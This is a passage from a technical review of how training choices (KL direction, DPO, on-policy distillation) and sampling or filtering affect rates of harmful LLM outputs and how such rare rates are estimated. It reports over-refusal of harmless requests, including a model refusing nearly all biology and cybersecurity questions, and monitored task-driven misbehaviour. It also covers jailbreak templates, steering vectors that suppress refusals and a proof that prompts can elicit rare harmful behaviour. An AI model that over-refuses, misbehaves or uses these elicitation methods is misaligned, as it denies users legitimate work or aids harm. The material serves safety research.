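Training details can matter as much as the choice of method. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) cuts both answers in each DPO pair to the length of the shorter one. This concentrates training on the opening words, where a model usually either refuses or complies. On 500 harmful requests from AdvBench, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge, the change reduced unsafe answers from 54.8% to 17.9% for Mistral-7B and from 21.7% to 12.7% for Llama-3-8B.

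### Filtered fine-tuning against on-policy training

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of training reasoning models on the same 40,000 prompts. One, SafeChain, is supervised fine-tuning on answers from a larger model. In another, ThinkSafe, the model writes its own answers with an instruction to refuse harmful requests, Llama Guard discards the unsafe answers, and the model is fine-tuned on the rest.

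The third method, OPSA, trains a student model on-policy, using answers the student writes without any special instruction. At each token, training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards those of a teacher, a frozen copy of the same model that is instructed to refuse harmful prompts and help with harmless ones. The loss is an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL.

The table gives the average harmful rate on three benchmarks (HarmBench, StrongReject and WildJailbreak), again with Llama Guard as the judge. The last two columns give over-refusal, the rate at which a model refuses harmless requests.

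| Model | Before | SafeChain | ThinkSafe | OPSA | Over-refusal, ThinkSafe | Over-refusal, OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9% | 46.7% | 19.0% | 15.4% | 14.8% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2% | 40.5% | 13.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3% | 34.0% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3% | 51.1% | 42.0% | 32.3% | 13.9% | 6.3% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8% | 34.4% | 10.0% | 8.8% | 8.0% | 4.1% |

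SafeChain and ThinkSafe use the same likelihood loss, but ThinkSafe's harmful rate is 24 percentage points lower on average. OPSA's rate is another 5 points lower. The source and filtering of the training answers therefore mattered much more here than the choice between likelihood training and on-policy training. In the largest Qwen model, filtered fine-tuning had a slightly lower harmful rate than OPSA, so likelihood training does not inevitably leave a high rate of harmful outputs.

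A low average rate of harmful answers can hide weaknesses. Fu and colleagues tested models on 159 harmful tasks from HarmBench, adding jailbreak templates (wordings that people have written to get past a model's refusals). The ThinkSafe version of Qwen3-8B answered harmfully only 1.4% of the time, but at least one template worked for 90.6% of the tasks. For OPSA, the figures were 0.7% and 61.6%.

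### Changing only the direction

None of these studies compares how often models produce harmful outputs after training with reward-weighted likelihood and with a policy gradient when only the direction of the KL differs. Four distillation studies come close, because each compares forward and reverse KL between a student and a safer teacher.

Fu and colleagues did this with Qwen3-0.6B, keeping the data, schedule and other settings the same:

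| Loss at each token | Harmful answers | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 11.8% | 10.3% |
| Reverse KL | 13.6% | 8.5% |
| Equal mixture | 15.4% | 6.4% |

The student trained with forward KL was the least harmful, although the label "mass-covering" might suggest the opposite. The teacher refuses harmful requests, so a student that covers the teacher's distribution learns to refuse them too. Forward KL also raises the probability of rare tokens faster than reverse KL does, so the student may learn sooner to refuse. Some of its refusals may then spread to harmless requests, which would fit the higher over-refusal.

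The result is weak evidence for either direction because it comes from one small model and one random seed. If the direction drove the result, the mixture should fall between its two components, but it has more harm and less over-refusal than both. Differences of two points may therefore be noise.

Reverse KL performed better in two other studies. Qin and colleagues use a teacher that sees an English translation of each request and reasons in English, while the student sees the request only in its original language. In their experiments, reverse KL gave a lower rate of harmful answers than forward KL on both models.

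Li and colleagues also report that forward KL was worse than reverse KL for teaching refusals. Their teacher is a copy of the model that refuses everything because a vector is added to its internal activations. Their loss sums the reverse-KL terms over only 50 tokens associated with refusal. Leaving out the other tokens shifts the minimum to 1/e of each token's target probability, as happens with a DPO penalty that covers only the outputs in the dataset. If the teacher puts 90% on the selected tokens, the loss is therefore lowest when the student puts 33% on them. Forward KL restricted to the same tokens would instead push the student to put all its probability on them. If the comparison kept this restriction, switching the direction of the KL also changed the probabilities the student was trained toward.

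*It Takes Two* (2026) measures how much private information AI assistants leak. Training with forward KL led to less leakage than training with reverse KL, but made the model less useful. The method trains a student towards two teachers at once, one that shares the information a task needs and one that withholds information the task doesn't need. When the teachers are weighted equally, the best policy under reverse KL is proportional to the square root of the product of their probabilities, and the best policy under forward KL is the average of their probabilities. If the first teacher discloses a private fact 50% of the time and the second 0.1% of the time, the ideal reverse-KL policy discloses it 3% of the time and the ideal forward-KL policy 25%. Since forward KL leaked less in the experiment, the training process must have had a larger effect than the difference between the ideal policies.

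In these studies the teacher supplies a probability for every token, so even forward KL directly lowers the probability of a harmful token that the student overuses. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, supplies only one correct token at each position. The closest test of the original question would repeat the Lean experiment, which varied α with a fixed target and on-policy samples, but replace the proof checker with a harm classifier.

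### Preference data and diversity

*Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) introduced f-DPO, which replaces the reverse-KL penalty behind DPO with other divergences, and tested it on data that included human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Reverse KL usually matched the preferences best but reduced the variety of the outputs. The study measured preferences, so it does not show how many outputs were harmful. It also varied the regulariser rather than the fitting divergence.

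The form of the loss suggests why a forward penalty would leave more probability on a rejected answer. Let u be an output's probability divided by its reference probability. Apart from a constant, DPO's implied reward is β · log u under the reverse penalty and −β/u under the forward one. Suppose β is 0.1 and the preferred answer keeps its reference probability. To reach a margin of 1, the reverse version has to make the rejected answer about 22,000 times less likely than its reference probability, and the forward version only 11 times. The forward version's loss therefore levels off much sooner as the rejected answer becomes less likely.

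The usual account of output variety after training comes from *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023). Supervised fine-tuning gave more varied outputs than reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but RLHF generalised better to unfamiliar inputs. The two methods differ in the direction of the KL divergence, but also in the use of a reward model and on-policy samples, so the comparison could not show which of these caused the results.

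Janiak and colleagues repeated much of Kirk and colleagues' work with more methods, drawing 16 answers per prompt. Their combined diversity score, an average of three measures, was similar for all methods. But one of those measures compares the meanings of answers using sentence embeddings, and by that measure every alignment method except ORPO was less diverse than the supervised model. The loss of diversity that Kirk and colleagues reported therefore depends partly on the measure used. ORPO also left the most harm of the four trained methods on the unfamiliar prompts. This fits the usual view of likelihood training, but one method is weak evidence for it.

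### Learning from imperfect labels

The demonstrations in a supervised dataset may contain mistakes, and a model that fits the data closely copies them. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, study this problem in a strong model trained on a weaker model's predictions. They expected forward KL to make the strong model overfit the weaker model's errors, and reverse KL to make it concentrate on the weaker model's confident predictions.

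In most settings, strong models trained with reverse KL performed better than those trained with forward KL and were more robust to noisy labels. Yao and colleagues also prove that if training changes only the last layer of a sufficiently capable model, a model trained with reverse KL outperforms its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. The experiments measure performance on tasks with correct answers and do not test for harmful outputs. If the supervisor were confident in a wrong answer, reverse KL would also train the model toward that answer.

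### Forgetting earlier safety training

A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may lose some of those refusals when it later trains on an unrelated task. Experiments mostly find that reinforcement learning preserves old behaviour better than supervised fine-tuning, even though supervised fine-tuning minimises forward KL, which is supposed to retain probability everywhere.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks, then tested them on the others. For supervised fine-tuning, they used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter model. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

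| Training task | Supervised: trained task | Supervised: other tasks | GRPO: trained task | GRPO: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| General knowledge | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |

The other tasks included two safety test sets, but Chen and colleagues report only an average across all the other tasks. The table therefore shows that supervised fine-tuning can cause a lot of forgetting, but not how much of it was in safety.

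This is compatible with the label "mass-covering", because forward KL covers only its target, here the new dataset. If that dataset contains no harmful requests, the loss does not reward keeping the old refusals, and training on the new task can weaken them because both depend on shared parameters. Covering the old behaviour would require including it in the target, for example by mixing safety examples into the new data.

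Chen and colleagues instead explain the difference through a simulation with two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for a new task. When the policy had a single peak, its overlap with the old curve fell by 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. When the policy had two peaks, the overlap fell by 0.12 under forward KL, while reverse KL moved the second peak to the new task and left the first largely intact.

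The simulation also does not isolate the effect of KL direction. The forward-KL policy trained only on samples from the new curve, so nothing in its data trained it to keep the old one. It also used a learning rate 15 times that of the reverse-KL policy, because it failed to learn the new task at the lower rate. When the new task lay further from the policy's second peak, the reverse-KL policy also began to forget the old curve.

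On-policy sampling is a better-supported explanation than the direction of the KL divergence for why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, removing GRPO's KL penalty barely changed how much the models forgot, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Models trained with plain REINFORCE also forgot little. Supervised fine-tuning caused much less forgetting when the model generated new training answers at the start of each epoch, but not when it generated them all before training.

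Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose a more general rule, which is that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model from its starting point, measured by KL(π₀||π) on the new task. This distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in language models. The rule may not be universal, since Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 in their own models.

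The image experiment also shows that fitting a model by likelihood need not cause forgetting. The task was to label a digit with any number of the same parity, so many sets of labels were equally correct. Supervised training on an arbitrary correct set caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues then calculated the correct labels closest to the original model's predictions, and supervised training on those caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. If "closest" means the smallest KL(π||π₀), these labels follow the filtered target. Training on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning also matched reinforcement learning, so forgetting depended on the distribution the model learned rather than the algorithm.

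*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* tested forward and reverse KL in distillation, each with on-policy and off-policy samples. Forward KL performed about equally well with either, whereas reverse KL was more sensitive to the source of the samples and deteriorated at high learning rates. The learning rate predicted forgetting better than the source of the samples or the direction of KL did. Studies that tune each method separately may therefore mistake an effect of the learning rate for an effect of the objective.

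### What else changes with the direction

Negative gradients are a serious confound in comparisons of harm. In *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2025) trained models to maximize likelihood on 20,000 ordinary instructions and added a penalty based on 1,000 harmful answers from an earlier version of the model. They tested one penalty that lowers the probability of the harmful answers and another that moves predictions away from the meaning of those answers. After 500 updates with either penalty, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of Llama-7B's answers to 518 toxic prompts. KTO, which also used the harmful answers, did worse.

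This is strong evidence that adding a negative gradient can remove common harmful outputs while the rest of the training remains a forward-KL fit. With zero of 518 answers flagged, the true rate could still be about 0.6%. Negative gradients seem to matter much less for forgetting. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) summarises Shenfeld and colleagues' results as showing no discernible effect after accounting for on-policy sampling.

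*LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (Haldar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) finds that data contrasting compliance with refusal improves safety more than ordinary preference data. In an ordinary preference pair, both answers may be safe or both harmful, so the model learns less about when to refuse. If an experiment trains one method on demonstrations and another on preference pairs, a difference in safety may therefore come from the data as well as the loss.

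Differences in β are another confound, because β changes the target. Janiak and colleagues adjusted PPO's penalty to keep its divergence from the reference model below 6, since false refusals rose steeply above that. PPO's harmful rate in their table therefore depends partly on how many false refusals they were willing to accept. Weighting supervised fine-tuning's samples by exp(r/β) would give it the same target as PPO, but none of the comparisons of whole methods does this.

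## Measuring harmful outputs too rare to sample

The lowest harmful rates in those experiments were around 1%, or zero out of a few hundred answers. Tests of that size cannot compare training methods at the rates that matter in deployment. Over a billion queries, even a rate of one in a million would produce about 1,000 harmful outputs. If a model gives 10,000 answers and none is harmful, its true rate could still be 0.03%, since a model with that rate would give 10,000 harmless answers in a row about 5% of the time. In general, n harmless answers with no harmful ones put a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the rate, so showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million harmless answers.

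Comparing two policies takes even more data. A tester would need about 24 million answers from each policy to have an 80% chance of telling a rate of two in a million from one in a million. The judge would also have to be almost perfect. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a true rate of one in a million would be measured as about a hundred in a million.

### The same question 10,000 times

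Most safety benchmarks draw only one or a few answers to each prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks. The table gives the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, so it gives one fixed answer per request.

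| Model | Greedy decoding | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B did slightly better than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 it did worse.

Some of these harmful answers may be mistakes by the judge, which was another language model. A judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests, even if none were harmful. The actual judge did so for only 17.9% of the requests to Olmo, so its false-positive rate on Olmo's answers was at most about one in 50,000, assuming its errors fall evenly across requests. The rate could be higher for the other models, whose answers differ.

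### Importance sampling over a model's answers

Drawing 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive, and Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling. Their proposal q is a version of the model that produces harmful answers more often, and the usual weights correct for the change:

π(H) = average over q of [π(y)/q(y)], counting only the harmful answers.

Suppose the policy answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 samples and the proposal does so half the time. Five hundred direct samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. Five hundred samples from the proposal would contain about 250 harmful answers with an average weight of 1/5,000, which gives the right estimate of 1/10,000.

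The proposal is the policy itself with a vector added to its internal activations to make refusals less likely. Mixing the policy's probabilities into the proposal's at each token, and returning to the policy after the first few tokens, keep the proposal close enough to the policy that no importance weight becomes enormous. The ideal proposal would be the policy's own distribution restricted to harmful answers. Angell and colleagues choose the settings that come closest to this ideal in forward KL, which RePULSe also uses to train its proposal.

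With 1,000 samples per request, the importance sampling estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. Across all the tests, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for the same accuracy. The comparison cannot validate estimates of much lower rates, because direct sampling is imprecise when harmful answers are rare. For example, ten harmful answers in 10,000 are compatible with any rate from 0.05% to 0.18%. The comparison also left out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answers. For one request, the estimated rate for Phi-4 was five in a trillion, which is too low to check by direct sampling.

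The estimates also varied a lot with wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to get past the refusals. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst rewording. Direct sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers in fewer samples. A low π(H) for one prompt is therefore weak evidence that π(H) is low for another, even one with the same meaning.

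The method requires access to the model's weights. The experiments covered only single-turn requests to models that do not reason before answering, and they did not compare training objectives. But the same estimator could measure π(H) in two policies whose training objectives differ only in the direction of the KL divergence.

### Random prompts and activation extrapolation

In earlier work, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied small transformers with one, two or four layers that always output the most likely next token, so only the prompt varied. They generated prompts from eight simple random distributions, such as strings of English words, and estimated how often a prompt would make the model output a particular token. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. They measured these by running 4.3 billion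 prompts, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

Two of the methods use importance sampling over prompts. They use the model's gradients to search for prompts that make the target token more likely, then reweight the results. If the search finds no prompt that triggers the token, the estimate is zero.

Activation extrapolation estimates the probability of an output without finding such a prompt. Wu and Hilton's main version records the model's internal activations just before the output layer for n random prompts. It splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and the other containing the remainder. It then pairs every first part with every remainder, which gives n² artificial activations, or 4.3 billion from 65,536 prompts. The estimate is the share of these that would make the model output the target token. It is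 accurate only if the two parts are independent, which being uncorrelated does not guarantee.

Importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolation, and both beat direct sampling. Wu and Hilton still see a case for extrapolation, because the probability of some failures is easier to estimate than an example is to find. A cryptographic hash function, for example, scrambles its input so well that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random. If training could lower such an estimate, it might reduce failures that no search had found.

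*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, by Parulekar and Liu (2026), qualifies this ranking. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not know. Without that adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while extrapolation tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu propose a third method, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with many activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, varies them and repeats. If each round keeps a tenth of the activations, eight rounds correspond to a probability of one in 100 million.

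When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method was the most accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with extrapolation on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, extrapolation did best because its errors were mostly overestimates. Parulekar and Liu suggest that such a method might be preferable for audits of catastrophic risks. The reference values for the rarest tokens are uncertain, since an event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

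All of these results concern single tokens in very small models. A harmful answer usually takes many tokens, and a developer worried about one particular token could block it.

### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

Even perfect estimates for the tested prompts would not cover the prompts that users write later. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts the risk from those prompts using extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. The researchers estimate the probability p that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of the share of queries that reach each score, and extend the line to larger numbers of queries.

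Under this line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 10⁻⁶ probability of producing a harmful output, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. A test in which every query almost always gets a safe answer can therefore predict a sizeable risk in deployment.

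Jones and colleagues tested the method on automatically generated queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for as many as 90,000 queries, or 500,000 when forecasting the chance of any harmful output. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten. The baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores.

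| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold | 0.76–0.84 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Chance of any harmful output, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

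Most of these tests forecast the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. The average error for the worst query was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues later combined their importance-sampling estimates with the same theory and used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst risks among the other 70%. This test was fairly easy, since a random split probably puts rewordings of the same request in both groups.

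Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries. They did not test what happens when users change their behaviour or adapt their queries to the model. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion would also mean extrapolating across six orders of magnitude, twice as far as they tested.

### What developers publish

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, mostly cover much higher rates. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get past its cybersecurity refusals, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If such a test had 1,000 requests, the 91.5% would be accurate to about two percentage points. That is enough to show a large improvement between models, but not to measure a rate of one in a million. The requests are also deliberately difficult, so the remaining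 8.5% is not the failure rate in ordinary use.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 answered single requests harmlessly slightly less often than Claude Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. As an agent, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. Anthropic ran the agent tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production, so they come closer to measuring the policy itself.

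The lowest published rates come from monitoring real use. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 showed a kind of misbehaviour aimed at completing the user's task in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Monitoring covers far more outputs than a benchmark can, but it counts only what the monitor detects. A rate just under 0.01% would still mean almost 100,000 cases in a billion completions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

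These figures provide little evidence about forward or reverse KL, because developers train such models in several stages, usually including both likelihood training and reinforcement learning, and then add filters. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. The two products can therefore have very different rates of harmful output even though their trained policy is identical.

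### Can a prompt make any rare output likely?

Even an extremely low rate of harmful outputs may offer little protection against a determined user. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2023) proves under certain assumptions that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt makes that behaviour likely. The paper treats the model as a mixture of a well-behaved and a badly behaved component. By Bayes' rule, a prompt more typical of the badly behaved component gives that component more weight.

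Suppose the bad component starts with a weight of one in a million, and each sentence of the prompt is twice as likely under it as under the good one. Each sentence then doubles the odds of the bad component, so 20 sentences raise its weight to about 50% and 27 raise it to 99%. If training had cut the starting weight by another factor of 1,000, the user would need only ten more sentences. The required prompt length grows with the logarithm of the reduction, so making harm rarer adds little security under these assumptions.

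The proof requires more than a non-zero probability of harmful output. The prompt must also be able to keep adding evidence for the bad component, and the model must update on that evidence according to Bayes' rule. A model that ignored its prompt and gave a harmful answer one time in a million would not meet these conditions, because no prompt could raise that probability. Developers train models on how to respond to prompts, and can teach them to refuse even when the prompt strongly suggests a harmful continuation. The theorem does not settle whether real models learn to do this for all prompts, which is an empirical question.

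The theorem also does not show that users can find the prompt, or that it would fit within a length limit or pass an input filter. Wolf and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback could let a shorter prompt work by separating the two components more sharply. Angell and colleagues found that rewording had large effects, which is consistent with the general picture that small changes in a prompt can greatly shift the odds, but their results do not test the mixture assumption.

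### Exact zeros from truncation and filters

Training a softmax policy cannot reduce a probability to exactly zero, but changing how the model samples its outputs can. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability reaches p. Any answer that needs an excluded token becomes impossible. If every harmful answer to a prompt had to begin with a token with 0.1% probability, top-p sampling with p = 0.95 would normally rule out all of those answers.

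However, truncation selects tokens by probability, so it can also make harmful outputs more likely. Suppose 85% of answers to a prompt begin with a refusal, 6% begin with a harmful reply, and the other 9% begin with rarer, safe tokens. Top-p sampling at 90% keeps the first two groups and removes the rest, which raises the harmful share from 6% to 6.6%.

Greedy decoding, the extreme case, gives each request a probability of harm of exactly 0 or 1 and removes all variety. In the test by Angell and colleagues, it gave safe answers to most requests, including many that produced harm under repeated sampling. But Llama-3.1-8B still answered about five of the 313 requests harmfully, and with greedy decoding it would answer those harmfully every time.

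An output filter instead selects answers by their content. As in GUARD, the method of Kim and colleagues, the model generates another answer whenever the checker rejects one. If the checker misses a fraction m of harmful answers and wrongly rejects a fraction f of safe ones, filtering multiplies the odds of harm by m/(1 − f). With 0.01% harm before filtering, a 1% miss rate and a 5% false-rejection rate, about one in a million delivered answers is harmful. At the rates derived earlier for exact gradients, plain reward training would need about 100 times as many updates to achieve the same reduction.

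Retrying takes little extra computation when most answers pass, but if the policy answers a prompt harmfully 99% of the time, it takes about 100 attempts on average to get an acceptable answer. With a perfect checker, retrying leaves the proportions among accepted answers unchanged.

Deployed systems may instead refuse a request or hand it to another model, and some users then have harmless requests rejected. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes outside tests of Claude Fable 5 in which the testing company Vals AI reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. In a test of long agentic tasks, the model refused about 35% and switched to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic later cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, but continued to block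 dual-use work such as virology.

The calculation with a 1% miss rate also assumes that the checker catches harm that survives training as reliably as it catches harm in general. This is unlikely if the developer uses the same reward model to train the policy and to check its answers. Training will already have removed much of the harm that the reward model detects, and the checker will pass most of what remains.
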